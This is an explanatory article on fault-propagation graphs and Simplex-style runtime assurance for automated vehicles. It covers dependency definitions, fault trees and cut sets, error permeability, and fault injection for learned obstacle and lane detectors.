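# Fault propagation in dependency graphs: when a learned component can affect a safety decision

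## What does a fault-propagation graph show?

A fault-propagation graph is a diagram of a technical system in which each node is a component and each arrow shows how a fault in one component can affect the next. Engineers use it to find which components could corrupt a safety-critical output if they failed. Machine learning has given these graphs a new use. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, and nobody can currently verify a large one fully, whereas an engineer can prove a good deal about a short geometric rule. Designers of automated vehicles want to use both in the same car and have them exchange information.

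*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a car's learned driving software with a simple safety monitor. The monitor searches for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. When the learned software misses something the car could hit, the monitor brings the car to a full stop. The monitor has no information about lanes, so it will also stop the car for harmless obstacles in the next lane.

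The learned software already works out the lane boundaries, and the monitor could brake less if it read them. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), safety certification standards forbid a safety layer to use such unverifiable information. The paper nevertheless derives a condition under which it would allow this, which is roughly that no path in the graph joins the lane detector to the obstacle detector that the monitor covers.

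A stripped-down version of their car has six parts.

| Letter | Component | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| L | lidar | E, B, S |
| E | learned feature encoder, or preprocessing stage | M |
| M | learned obstacle detector | A |
| B | learned lane detector | A |
| S | safety monitor | A |
| A | final driving command, such as "brake" | none |

The link under dispute would add one more arrow, from B to S.

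A path is a chain of arrows followed in their direction, such as L → E → M → A. If a path leads from one component to another, the first is upstream of the second, and the second is downstream of the first. E is therefore upstream of M, and A is downstream of every other component in the car. Bansal and colleagues call B and M independent because no path runs between them in either direction. The two are independent only in this graph sense, since L is upstream of both. Bansal and colleagues also assume that no path returns to its starting point, which makes the drawing a directed acyclic graph. An engineer can read the graph forward from a suspect component to find what it might harm, or backward from A to find what might harm the driving command.

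Tracing arrows backward from A leads to M, even though S monitors M. In Perception Simplex, a fault in M reaches A only if S is also faulty. Plain arrows cannot represent this condition, so the analyst has to account for the monitor's effect separately.

Arrows in a fault-propagation graph point the opposite way from those in a traditional software dependence diagram. In the traditional diagram, as Jackson and Kang describe it in *Property-Part Diagrams*, an arrow runs from X to Y when X depends on Y. In a fault-propagation graph it runs from Y to X, because a fault in Y can affect X. Reversing every arrow converts one diagram into the other without losing information, but a reader who confuses them will look for the source of a fault among the components it affects.

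### What travels along an arrow

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary that most of this literature uses. A failure is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the component's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide how far back to trace. A fault can lie dormant for years before something activates it, and many errors never cause a failure.

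Suppose the fault in M is that its training data contained hardly any white trailers seen from the side. When a white trailer crosses the road, the network's internal features do not pick it out, which is an error. M then outputs a list of obstacles without the trailer, which is a failure. For A, the wrong list is an external fault, and the sequence repeats. A plans a route straight through the trailer (error), then issues a command to keep up speed (failure). The arrow from M to A represents this whole process.

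The example is realistic. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal collisions with public investigation reports. In three, the driving software did not detect a truck, a crash attenuator or a white semi-trailer in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, changes in how the software classified a pedestrian led it to ignore her. They add that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

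Fault, error and failure are separate terms because time can pass between a fault and the failure it causes. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes a system that passes through a series of internal states and behaves properly until the last. The damage may have occurred in a much earlier state and persisted unnoticed through the states in between. Fault tolerance depends on this interval, during which a check such as a safety monitor can find the error and stop it from becoming a failure.

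Bansal and colleagues use the terms more loosely. They adopt the 2004 definition of a fault, but they count a node in their graph as faulty when its output is wrong, for instance when it misses an obstacle. Strictly speaking, that is a failure. This matters little as long as one remembers that wrong outputs travel along the arrows and that a bug in M is not copied into A.

### Using a component without depending on it

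Bansal and colleagues draw an arrow only where one component *depends* on another. They leave out cases of mere *use* because, if every exchange of data had an arrow, nearly everything in a modern car would be upstream of the brakes and the graph would be useless. The distinction comes from Lui Sha, the Illinois computer scientist who devised the Simplex design. *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on his, defines both terms. X depends on Y if the correctness of X's service depends on Y's correctness. For a critical service, X uses Y without depending on it if that service functions correctly despite *all* of Y's faults. A system is well formed if its critical components may use less critical ones but never depend on them.

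The word "all" makes this test strict, because a fault can't be dismissed as unlikely. The definition covers only a particular critical service, so X can depend on Y for its speed or comfort and still pass.

Aircraft have long used this arrangement. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the most demanding level for airborne software, that takes steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to be certified above Level C. The overall flight control still has to meet Level A.

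In the running example, S already reads the output of M to check for what M missed. The graph has no arrow from M to S, because S searches the lidar data for obstacles whatever M reports. But if B misplaces a lane boundary by a metre, so that a stopped car straight ahead appears to be in the next lane, S eases off the throttle when it should brake hard. By Sha's definition, S then depends on B for its critical service. Bansal and colleagues draw the arrow from B to S, give up the assumption that S never goes wrong, and defend the link by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe in any case.

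### Joe's sorting program

Sha's standard illustration of safe use is a homework exercise. A student named Joe has to write a program that sorts a list, and he must not fail the course. He remembers bubble sort, which is simple but slow, because the work grows with the square of the list's length. Quicksort is much faster but harder to write, and he has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F.

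Joe solves this by handing in both algorithms. His program runs quicksort, checks the result, and falls back on bubble sort if the check finds a mistake. The check is quick because it only has to compare neighbours in one pass through the list. For a thousand items that takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take as many as 499,500. Joe then gets an A or a B, instead of the even chance of an A or an F he would have with quicksort alone.

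Guarding against a wrong order is not enough, because a bad quicksort can cause other faults. It might overwrite the memory that holds bubble sort or the check, so it needs a separate address space. It might never finish, so there has to be a time-out. It might also use so much processor time that nothing else can run, so the slides prescribe a limit on its processor cycles.

The worst possibility is that quicksort damages the list. If it overwrites every item with a zero, the result is in order and passes the check. If it drops half the items and then fails the check, bubble sort sorts only the half that remains. Joe's remedy is to give quicksort an operation that rearranges items on a protected list, instead of the list itself, so that the same items are still there at the end whatever quicksort does.

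In Sha's finished design, the two sorting programs run in two virtual machines, a verified object called "permute" does the rearranging and checking, and a timer is set according to the fast program's stated speed. The output is then correct no matter what sorter takes the fast program's place, even a person.

When quicksort works correctly, it determines the position of every item in the output. Even so, the graph has no arrow from quicksort to the output for the property "the output contains the input items in order". Removing that arrow took five measures: the check with its backup, the separate memory, the time-out, the processor limit and the protected list. Leaving out any one of them brings the arrow back, so a safety component that "only reads" an untrusted one can still be affected by its faults. The arrow remains for the property "the output arrives quickly", which Joe can accept.

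### The ventilator

The slides also discuss a real death, reported in a patient-safety newsletter in 2005. A 32-year-old woman was under general anaesthesia for gallbladder surgery when the surgeon asked for an X-ray. The anaesthesiologist stopped the ventilator for the picture. The technician could not get the film out from under the table, and the anaesthesiologist went to help, but the table's gears had jammed. When he later noticed the patient's dangerously slow heartbeat on the monitor, he realised he had never switched the ventilator back on.

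One remedy is to let a computer coordinate the machines, but then there is a path from that computer to the patient's breathing. In the first architecture on the slides, a master controller on a Linux server sends the ventilator and the X-ray machine their "stop" and "restart" commands, and makes sure the ventilator is not off for too long. If the server crashes or the network drops out after "stop" and before "restart", the patient is again left without ventilation.

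The other architecture moves one function, restarting, into the ventilator. The controller can still tell the ventilator to pause, but the ventilator restarts when its own hardware timer runs out. If the server crashes, the worst result is now a spoiled X-ray. A timer alone doesn't quite satisfy Sha's "all", because a faulty controller might send a new "pause" as soon as each one expires. The ventilator would also have to refuse pauses that come too close together. With that limit in place, it uses the controller but does not depend on it for the ventilation that keeps the patient alive.

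### Where no check can recognise a right answer

A correctly sorted list is easy to recognise, but often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the system safe after a complex controller's command is carried out. If so, the architecture accepts the command without having to show it is correct; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

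A safety decision has to take into account what the system is about to do as well as its current state. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe in the ordinary sense because it has hit nothing, but at that speed it will reach the wall in one second. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the much older 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

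Runtime assurance covers designs in which a verifiable component monitors and limits an unverified one while the system runs. Simplex, the best-known example, suits neural networks well because it places no requirements on the unverified component. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for an inverted pendulum and a small rover. They ran the network and the safety functions on a single chip, in two domains separated by a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines).

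Their architecture even lets the monitor read the network's output or its internal activations. This sounds like what Bansal and colleagues say the standards forbid, but how the monitor uses what it reads matters a good deal. If a suspicious activation can only add a reason to switch to the safe controller, a misleading one reduces performance. In the running example, however, lane information can cancel a reason to brake, so a wrong value can cause a collision.

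Crenshaw acknowledges that a Simplex system can withstand only the faults its developers anticipated, and that the early pendulum prototype could not have handled a faulty sensor. In the automated car, the lidar L is in the same position as that sensor, upstream of both the learned detector and the monitor.

### Where the idea came from

Dependence diagrams appear to go back to the software engineer David Parnas, who in 1979 defined a relation he called "uses". As Jackson and Kang quote him, A uses B if there are situations in which A's correct functioning depends on the availability of a correct B. The terms are easy to confuse, because Sha calls this relation "depending".

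Jackson and Kang also note that the definition requires only that such situations *exist*. An arrow therefore gives an engineer little information, since the dependence may matter once in a thousand hours or hardly at all. A missing arrow means that there is no such situation. They conclude that more follows from the absence of a dependence than from its presence, and safety arguments built on graphs rely on this. A missing arrow is also harder to justify, because it has to hold in every situation.

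Parnas's relation is all or nothing. Ding, Lee and Sha (2005), in *Dependency algebra*, refined it for real-time control systems by specifying which kinds of failure in one component lead to which kinds in the next. Engineers had long distinguished between components that fall silent, answer too late, give a wrong value, or behave arbitrarily. In Joe's program, a wrong value from quicksort turns into a late but correct answer. Ding and colleagues describe each relation between components with such mappings and use their algebra to evaluate them across the whole system. This is useful because the team that builds a component usually knows little about the system beyond that component's neighbours.

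Crenshaw, Gunter and colleagues (2007), in *The Simplex Reference Model*, applied the concern to whole architectures, explicitly to limit how far faults spread from unreliable components. Their model has a physical plant, a machine that controls it, a set of safety requirements, and a "domain model" that estimates the plant's state. The estimate needs its own requirement because the software has access only to the estimate, not to the plant's actual state. In Crenshaw's later illustration with a toy car on a walled track, the estimate of the car's position must be accurate to within 0.25 metres, the simple controller must keep the car 0.5 metres from the wall, and the complex controller must keep it 0.75 metres away.

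### One graph for each property

Jackson and Kang object more fundamentally that an arrow shows only whether one part relies on another, without showing how much or for what. A component that uses twenty others for trivial jobs therefore looks worse than one that depends entirely on a single component of doubtful reliability. The diagram also doesn't show the benefit of confining critical functions to a small part of the system.

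We can tell whether one part of a program depends on another only after specifying what each is supposed to guarantee. For example, a timer in the Java programming language is supposed to run a task at a fixed interval, but all its tasks share one thread of execution, so a slow task delays the rest. The timer therefore depends on the tasks it calls. If we weaken the specification so that the interval allows for the time the tasks take, the timer no longer depends on them, even though the code is unchanged.

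Their solution is to add the properties to the diagram as nodes, with arrows from each property to the parts that support it. They cite an analysis of a proton therapy machine, which treats tumours with a beam of particles. The critical property was that pressing the emergency button puts a block in the beam. That property depended on far fewer parts than the whole machine contains, though still more than one would like. A traditional diagram of the same machine would have been almost fully connected.

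An engineer can answer most of the complaint by choosing the safety property first and drawing the arrows for that property alone. Sha's definition, which refers to a "critical service", already suggests this. For the property "the car does not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane", S depends on B only if somebody connects them. For "the car does not drift out of its lane", B is upstream of A from the start, and S does not help because it looks only for obstacles. Each property has its own graph, and a link that changes one graph may leave the other unchanged. This approach requires somebody to write the properties down precisely, and it leaves out any property that nobody thought of.

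The rest of the objection concerns degree. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as a quantity that ranges from total (any failure of one system brings down the other) to none, and mention the yes-or-no relation as a narrower notion. Drawing more graphs does not show how strong a dependence is. Bansal and colleagues show this by labelling each arrow with the probability f that a fault in one component makes the next one faulty. Setting every f to 1 gives the all-or-nothing fault model of Perception Simplex.

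## How is the spread of a fault computed and measured?

A single probability on an arrow covers every type of wrong output. In a car, the type matters because a missed obstacle can cause a crash, while a false one usually causes needless braking. *Modular Architectural Representation and Analysis of Fault Propagation and Transformation* (Wallace, 2005) introduced the Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC), which keeps these cases separate. An engineer studies each component in isolation and records how it responds to each type of wrong input. A program then computes what happens when the components exchange data.

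An earlier notation, FPTN, let engineers draw failures flowing between modules. *Specification and use of component failure patterns* (Wolforth, 2010) reports that engineers had to rebuild an FPTN module whenever its component changed, because the module's description included where its failures went. An FPTC rule refers only to a component's own inputs and outputs, so engineers can reuse it with the component in another system.

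A component can create a failure through a fault of its own, pass on one it receives, change it into another type, or absorb it. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, gives an example with two components in a row. If both inputs to the first are late, its output is late, and if both have a grossly wrong value, so does its output. The second has a watchdog timer that triggers a satisfactory response when data arrive late, so lateness stops there. It also filters out gross value errors, but the filtering takes time, so grossly wrong values at both inputs to the first component make the second component's output late.

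Sljivo and colleagues distinguish "coarse" value failures, which anyone can detect because the value lies outside its permitted range, from "subtle" ones. The obstacle list that omits the white trailer is a subtle failure. Every entry in it is plausible, so a range check will not detect the omission.

### The car, worked forwards

This example covers the lidar L, the learned obstacle detector M, the safety monitor S and the driving command A. To keep the example small, M includes the encoder E, and the lane detector B is left out. S reads only the lidar. Each output can be correct, miss an obstacle, contain a false obstacle, arrive late, or have a wrong value, which here means that an obstacle appears farther away than it is. The lidar misses an obstacle when its data contain no points where the obstacle stands.

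M and S both reproduce any error in the lidar data, and either can also miss an obstacle by itself. A brakes as soon as either reports an obstacle that is close enough. The rules for A follow from this.

| Output of M | Output of S | Output of A |
|---|---|---|
| correct | anything except a false obstacle | correct |
| anything except a false obstacle | correct | correct |
| missed obstacle | missed obstacle | missed obstacle (no braking) |
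| missed, late or wrong value | missed, late or wrong value, unless both are missed | late braking |
| false obstacle | anything | needless braking |
| anything | false obstacle | needless braking |

Two inputs with five labels each make 25 combinations, but six lines cover them all because one entry can stand for several labels. FPTC has a wildcard for this, as well as variables that let an engineer write a rule such as "if the first input is absent, whatever is wrong with the second appears on the output" without listing every case.

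At the start, every arrow carries only the label "correct". The program applies each component's rules to the labels on its inputs, adds any new labels to that component's output, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing. The program always finishes because the number of labels is finite and it never removes one.

Suppose first that M can miss an obstacle through a fault of its own. The first pass adds "missed obstacle" to M's output. In the second pass, A may receive a miss from M along with a correct report from S. By the second line of the table, S's report overrides M's, so A's output is still correct. The second pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops.

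Now suppose instead that mud covers the lidar.

| Pass | Output of L | Output of M | Output of S | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 1 | correct or missed | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct or missed | correct or missed | correct or missed | correct |
| 3 | correct or missed | correct or missed | correct or missed | correct or missed |
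| 4 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The missed detection affects both branches, which join at A. There, S can no longer correct M because the obstacle is missing from the data of both.

In the third pass, the program tries all four combinations of "correct" and "missed" from M and S. Two of them cannot occur here, since the mud affects both components at once. The program stores a set of labels for each arrow but not which labels occur together, so it can warn about a combination that never happens. An engineer loses some time checking such a warning, but the missing information does not hide any danger.

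The answer also doesn't identify the cause. If L, M and S can all fail in the same run, A's output includes "missed obstacle", but we can't tell whether the lidar failure alone was enough. Finding out takes a separate run for each combination of faults, and Wolforth warns that the number of combinations can explode. A system with 100 possible component failures has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

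According to Sljivo and colleagues, FPTC also assumes that a given combination of input failures leads to only one combination of output failures. A neural network does not fit this assumption well. If a tenth of the lidar points are missing, M may miss a pedestrian in one scene and detect every obstacle in the next, so the engineer has to record the worse result. *ArChes* (2021), a method that generates fault models from the block diagrams used to program industrial controllers, also assumes the worst case for any type of block without a defined rule. For a large neural network, the worst case is that any type of failure can appear on the output, whatever the input was. The rule for M then contains no information, and the safety argument depends entirely on the rules for S and A. This is tolerable in a Simplex design, which is meant to work without any guarantees about M.

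### Backwards from a missed obstacle

A fault tree starts from the event that engineers want to avoid and works back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1961 under a US Air Force contract, to investigate how a missile might launch inadvertently. Wolforth recounts that Boeing then adopted it for commercial aircraft, and that NASA hired Boeing to analyse the entire Apollo system after the Apollo 1 launch-pad fire.

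For the car, the top event is that A fails to brake for an obstacle. By the rules above, this requires a miss from M and a miss from S. M misses the obstacle if M has a fault or L has one. S misses it if S has a fault or L has one. Substituting the causes gives

(M or L) and (S or L),

where each letter now stands for a fault in that component. L occurs in both brackets, so we can take it outside, just as one takes out a common factor in arithmetic:

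L or (M and S).

A cut set is a combination of faults that is sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one fault makes it insufficient. The minimal cut sets here are {L} and {M, S}. The combination {L, M} also leads to a missed obstacle, but it isn't minimal, because the fault in L is sufficient by itself. If we also allowed A to fail by itself, {A} would be another minimal cut set.

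The cut sets show what the forward method could show only after several runs. A single fault in M or S does no harm, but the lidar remains a single point of failure even with S added.

In avionics, engineers often still construct such trees by hand. Manolios, Siu and colleagues point out in *A Model-Based Framework for Analyzing the Safety of System Architectures* that each fault of interest needs its own tree, so 30 faults and five candidate architectures require 150 trees. They also found that people tend to leave out branches once trees pass a certain complexity. The missing branches usually have little effect on the probability of the top event, but the effect can be large. As we just did by hand, their program starts with the formula for the top event and replaces each component's inputs with the formulas of the components that supply them, until only basic faults remain. It then simplifies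 the result, partly by taking out common factors.

Manolios and colleagues allow only formulas built from "and", "or" and "at least n of", with no "not", because they assume that the absence of a fault never causes another fault. This restriction guarantees exactly one set of minimal cut sets. The assumption is not always true of a car. M might report a false obstacle at the moment when both M and S overlook a real one, and the car would then brake for the wrong reason but still avoid a collision. A formula without "not" counts this case as a failure, which is right for a safety analysis.

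*Reasoning with failures* (2020) describes a method that works backward from a failure at the output of a function in a safety system and computes the input failures that may have caused it. The paper treats soundness and completeness as separate properties to prove. The method is sound if every cause it computes could produce the failure, and complete if it finds every cause that could. Completeness matters more for a safety decision, because missing a cause leaves a route to an accident unguarded, while including an extra one only adds work.

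### Putting numbers on the cut sets

Suppose, using invented figures, that each time the car meets an obstacle, the lidar misses it with probability 1 in 100,000, M with probability 1 in 1,000, and S with probability 1 in 10,000. If the three faults are statistically independent, M and S both miss it with probability 1 in 10 million. The probability that either the lidar misses it or M and S both do is then about 1.01 in 100,000, and the lidar accounts for 99 per cent of that.

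Making M ten times more reliable would lower the total only to 1.001 in 100,000, a reduction of less than one per cent. The same improvement to the lidar would lower it to 0.11 in 100,000. S is still worth having, because without it the car would miss about 1 obstacle in 1,000, a hundred times as many as it does with S.

Taking L out of the brackets also matters for the arithmetic. Multiplying the probabilities of the two original brackets gives about 1.1 in 10 million, which is 90 times too low, because it treats the single lidar fault that appears in both brackets as two independent events.

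Multiplying the figures for M and S relies on a similar assumption, that S is no more likely than usual to miss the obstacles that M misses. Heavy rain, for example, could make both miss the same obstacle, and the pair would then fail much more often than 1 time in 10 million.

In the tree for needless braking, by contrast, the last two lines of A's rules mean that a false obstacle from either M or S is enough to make the car brake. Each is therefore a single point of failure, and adding S makes needless braking more frequent. This trade-off appears whenever engineers add a second check. In *Quantitative Fault Propagation Analysis for Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Briesemeister, Denker and colleagues model a brake-by-wire system, in which network messages replace the hydraulic connection between pedal and brakes. One protective measure is to run two identical copies of a component and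 compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, the pair sends nothing. This replaces a wrong message with a missing one, which improves integrity but reduces availability.

Silence is a good outcome when other components can do without the output. But a missing brake command may be just as dangerous as a wrong one, so the designers also need a second route for the message. Briesemeister and colleagues send identical copies through two separate switches, and the receiver takes whichever arrives first. This protects against a failed switch but not against an error in the sender.

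### What the modelling tools add

A more traditional technique, failure modes and effects analysis, lists every component failure in a table with its effect on the system. It normally covers one failure at a time, so in the car it would reveal {L} but not {M, S}.

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) produces both the fault trees and a table that includes combinations of faults. The engineer attaches a formula to each component, such as "the output is absent if the input is absent or the component malfunctions", and the tool joins the formulas along the connections in the system diagram. Wolforth explains that the analysis can begin with a rough diagram of functions and continue as designers assign these functions to hardware. Engineers must still write the formulas by hand, and an error in one appears in every tree that uses it.

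Component fault trees give each component its own small tree, with ports for the failures that enter and leave. An ordinary fault tree traces the routes to one particular accident, so the causes connected with a single component may be scattered across the tree. Component fault trees follow the structure of the machine instead. They also show a repeated cause only once, so in the car, both branches would point to the same lidar fault, which makes it harder to count the fault twice.

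AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, is an industry standard for describing embedded systems, including the processors on which the software runs. Its error annex adds states and transitions. In an example that Wolforth reproduces, a component moves from "error-free" to "failed" at a certain rate, can return through repair, and sends corrupted data with probability 0.8 while it is failed. Unlike a plain fault tree, this can represent a lidar that recovers when rain washes mud off it. The Software Engineering Institute's (2016) account of the annex covers the propagation of faults across a system and the recovery of individual components. Its earlier report (2014) applies AADL error models to an aircraft's wheel brakes and includes a fault tree and a failure modes table. The earlier report also shows an error passing from hardware to software through the "binding" between them,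 a route that a drawing of only the data connections would omit.

Manolios and colleagues are sceptical of several of these tools. HiP-HOPS can work on diagrams made in Simulink, a commercial modelling program. Simulink's manufacturer does not publish its exact semantics, so they consider it unclear what the resulting fault tree means in relation to the diagram. They argue that the error annex essentially requires users to write the fault tree themselves. AltaRica rejects any model that contains a loop, even when no failure can travel around the loop. They are promoting their own tool, but their observation that engineers who distrust the generated trees go back to drawing them by hand deserves attention.

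In *Model Transformation for Multi-objective Architecture Optimisation for Dependable Systems*, Mian (2014) converted AADL models into HiP-HOPS models and searched for good combinations of alternative parts. For an aircraft wheel brake, three solutions met the limits of 0.000015 for risk and 120 for cost. Using fault analysis to compare hundreds of possible designs before building one was hardly practical when each fault tree took an engineer days.

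In the methods so far, somebody states how failures pass through each component. With AADL's safety annex, the engineer can instead describe the component's normal behaviour and the ways in which a fault alters its output. A model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a system, then works out the consequences downstream. Wolforth says that formal methods of this kind need only the local failures, but take far more computing. They might reveal a route that nobody thought to write down. But they also need a description of normal behaviour, and nobody has one for M that is both precise and complete. An analyst can instead leave M's output unrestricted and let the model checker search for any output, however strange, that defeats S.

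In a timed failure propagation graph, each arrow has a shortest and a longest delay. Suppose a blocked lidar affects M's output after 50 to 100 milliseconds. If an alarm from M follows an alarm from the lidar by two seconds, the blockage does not explain M's alarm, and a mechanic should look for another fault. The delays also matter to the safety argument. If S's override takes up to 200 milliseconds to reach the brakes, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels up to four metres in that time, which the analyst has to include in the stopping distance. Albore, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2017) use a model checker to analyse the timing of failures in *A Model-Checking Approach to Analyse Temporal Failure Propagation with AltaRica*.

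### Where the probabilities come from

Every quantitative result above depends on the chance that a component develops a fault and the chance f that the fault affects the next component.

For hardware, the probability of a fault is calculated from a failure rate and the time over which the fault might occur. Manolios and colleagues attach both to every basic event. A lidar that fails once in 100,000 hours has a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 on a one-hour trip. The rate also depends on where the part operates, and their language lets an engineer change it for a part outside an aircraft's pressurised cabin.

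M does not wear out, so an hour of operation does not make it more likely to miss a trailer. Wolforth distinguishes random faults, such as corrosion, from systematic ones, which come from the design and recur predictably under the conditions that trigger them. M's misses are systematic. The figure of 1 in 1,000 reflects how often the car meets the kinds of scene that M gets wrong, and it changes with the city and the weather.

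The second number, on the arrow, can be measured as error permeability, which Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001) defined in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*. It is the probability that an error on a given input of a software module leads to an error on a given output. Because it assumes that the input is already wrong, it does not depend on how often errors arrive. A permeability close to zero means that the module usually stops errors on that input from reaching that output.

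Testers estimate permeability by fault injection. They run the software once undisturbed and record its outputs, then run it again with a deliberate error, such as a flipped bit in one input, and compare the outputs. If 600 of 4,000 injected errors change the output, the estimated permeability is 0.15. Hiller and colleagues tried this method on the control software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways.

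Multiplying the permeabilities along a path gives an estimate for the whole path. If the first module has a permeability of 0.15 and the next has 0.5, about 7.5 per cent of errors should pass through both. The calculation assumes that errors leaving the first module resemble those that testers injected into the second, which is often untrue. A range check in the first module blocks out-of-range values but passes plausible ones, which are also the most likely to get past a check in the second.

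A count of zero is also not enough to justify removing an arrow from the graph. If none of 4,000 injected errors reaches the output, the true permeability could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 (at 95 per cent confidence). This bound applies only to errors like the injected ones.

A single permeability for a connection can also hide great differences between types of error. In the brake-by-wire model, Briesemeister and colleagues write a separate formula for each type. A working network interface discards messages with the wrong address or timing, so these errors turn into missing messages, but it passes on wrong data unchanged. A list from M that omits the trailer would arrive on time, at the right address and uncorrupted, so the interface would not discard it.

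### Faults injected into driving software

Injecting faults at random is a poor way to find the dangerous ones in a self-driving car. A corrupted distance measurement makes no difference on an empty road, and most simulated driving takes place in similarly harmless situations.

*ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool for choosing better moments to inject faults. The researchers tested it on two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu. DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows represent probabilistic influence between quantities. The arrows follow the architecture of the driving software. Trained on data from simulated drives, the network estimates how the car would move if a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or the throttle command were corrupted at a given moment. DriveFI compares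 the distance the car would need to stop with the free distance around it. It selects the faults that the network predicts would leave too little room to stop, and the researchers then inject those faults in simulation.

DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none. These figures are for 2019 software, but they are still a reason to interpret f with caution.

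The 561 faults do not give a rate, because the tool searched specifically for dangerous faults. The random campaign sampled more or less evenly, and its results suggest that the chance of a fault leading to danger is close to zero. Both results are correct for the same software, because most faults at most moments do nothing, while a few faults at a few moments are almost certain to cause harm. f is therefore an average over very different situations. That average is the right measure for estimating accidents per million kilometres, provided the sample is large enough to include the rare dangerous moments. Sha's test of dependence requires the critical service to survive all of the other component's faults, so one confirmed case among the 561 is enough to show that the service depends on that component.

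### From injected faults to a detector's own mistakes

Classic fault injection imitates hardware faults by flipping a bit in memory, usually once, at a moment unrelated to the traffic. A learned detector's mistakes differ from these faults in ways that affect how far the mistakes spread.

The most important difference may be how long the fault lasts. Suppose the planner keeps an obstacle in memory until M has failed to report it in five successive frames. If M misses the obstacle with a probability of 1 in 10 in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if M misses the trailer because it has never learned what a white trailer looks like from the side, it will probably miss it in the next frame too, since the picture has barely changed. The probability of five misses in a row is then not far below 1 in 10. M has the same error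 rate per frame in both cases, but an injection campaign that drops obstacles at random would measure only the first, less dangerous case.

A detector's mistakes also depend on the scene, whereas testers choose when to inject a fault. M may do worst at night or in dense traffic, when the rest of the software is least able to recover. M's mistakes look like ordinary output, so they may all get past a check that catches most flipped bits.

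However, the downstream software receives only the values. If M's list lacks a trailer for 50 frames, a conventional planner does the same thing whether a network missed the trailer or a tester deleted it. A measured rate therefore carries over to the same error in the same situation, but it may not carry over to a different mix of errors and situations.

This suggests measuring f separately for each type of error and weighting the results by how often the detector makes each type. Suppose a planner turns 1 per cent of single-frame misses and 90 per cent of persistent misses into dangerous commands (again, invented figures). If 99 per cent of the injected errors last for a single frame, the campaign will give an f of about 0.019. If half of M's misses are persistent, the true value for the same planner is about 0.46, some 24 times higher.

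The weights have to come from M itself. Testers can run M on recorded drives in which people have marked every obstacle, collect its actual mistakes with their durations and surroundings, and replay these into the planner, so they don't have to guess what a realistic error looks like. But the recordings contain only scenes that somebody drove through, and if the detector's training data had hardly any white trailers, the test data may well have hardly any either.

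## What does the absence of a path prove?

An engineer needs to measure f only where a path exists. If no path leads from the learned detector M to the safety monitor S, the engineer can prove that M does not change what S reports, without testing M or knowing how it works.

Suppose that each component computes its output from the outputs of the components with arrows into it, together with a private disturbance. The disturbance stands for everything else that can affect the component, such as electrical noise or a flipped bit in its own memory. For M and S in the car, this gives

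M = m(E, u) and S = s(L, v),

where m and s are fixed functions, and u and v are the private disturbances. The scene in front of the car counts as part of the lidar's disturbance because no component in the drawing produces it.

If no path runs from M to S, then S gives the same output whatever M does, even if somebody replaces M with a random number generator. We can prove this by comparing two runs of the system in which M behaves differently but every other component has the same disturbance.

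1. List S and every component upstream of it. M is not on the list, since otherwise there would be a path from M to S.
2. Order the list so that each component comes after all those with arrows into it. This is always possible in a graph without loops.
3. The first component on the list has no arrows into it. Its output depends only on its disturbance, so it is the same in both runs.
4. Each later component takes its inputs only from components earlier on the list, because anything that feeds a component upstream of S is itself upstream of S. Its inputs and its disturbance are the same in both runs, so its output is too.
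5. S comes last, so its output is also the same.

In the car, the list contains only L and S. If engineers add the disputed link from the lane detector B, the list also includes B, so B can now change S, but M still cannot. The condition in Synergistic Simplex rules out paths between B and M in either direction. Applying the result once each way shows that a fault starting in one cannot alter the output of the other.

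### What the proof takes for granted

The proof fails if the graph is missing an arrow. For example, if M can use up memory that S needs, then v is not private to S, and M can change S even though the graph shows no path from M to S. The graph must also stay the same while the system runs. The proof covers only a single cycle, from one lidar scan to one driving command. Over several cycles, M can affect S because the car moves in response to A, which changes the next scan.

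Bansal and colleagues draw no arrow from M to S even though S reads M's list, so the result has to be restated. The new premise is that a component's critical service is correct if the component has no fault of its own and everything with an arrow into it is correct. Going down the list of components as before shows that S's critical service is correct whatever M does, if nothing on that list has a fault. This result is weaker because S's output may vary as long as it stays correct. For example, quicksort and bubble sort in Joe's sorting program may put two tied items in different orders, and both orders are correct.

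The result rules out M as the cause of a failure in S, but neither version shows that S is reliable. S may have a bug, or mud may cover the lidar.

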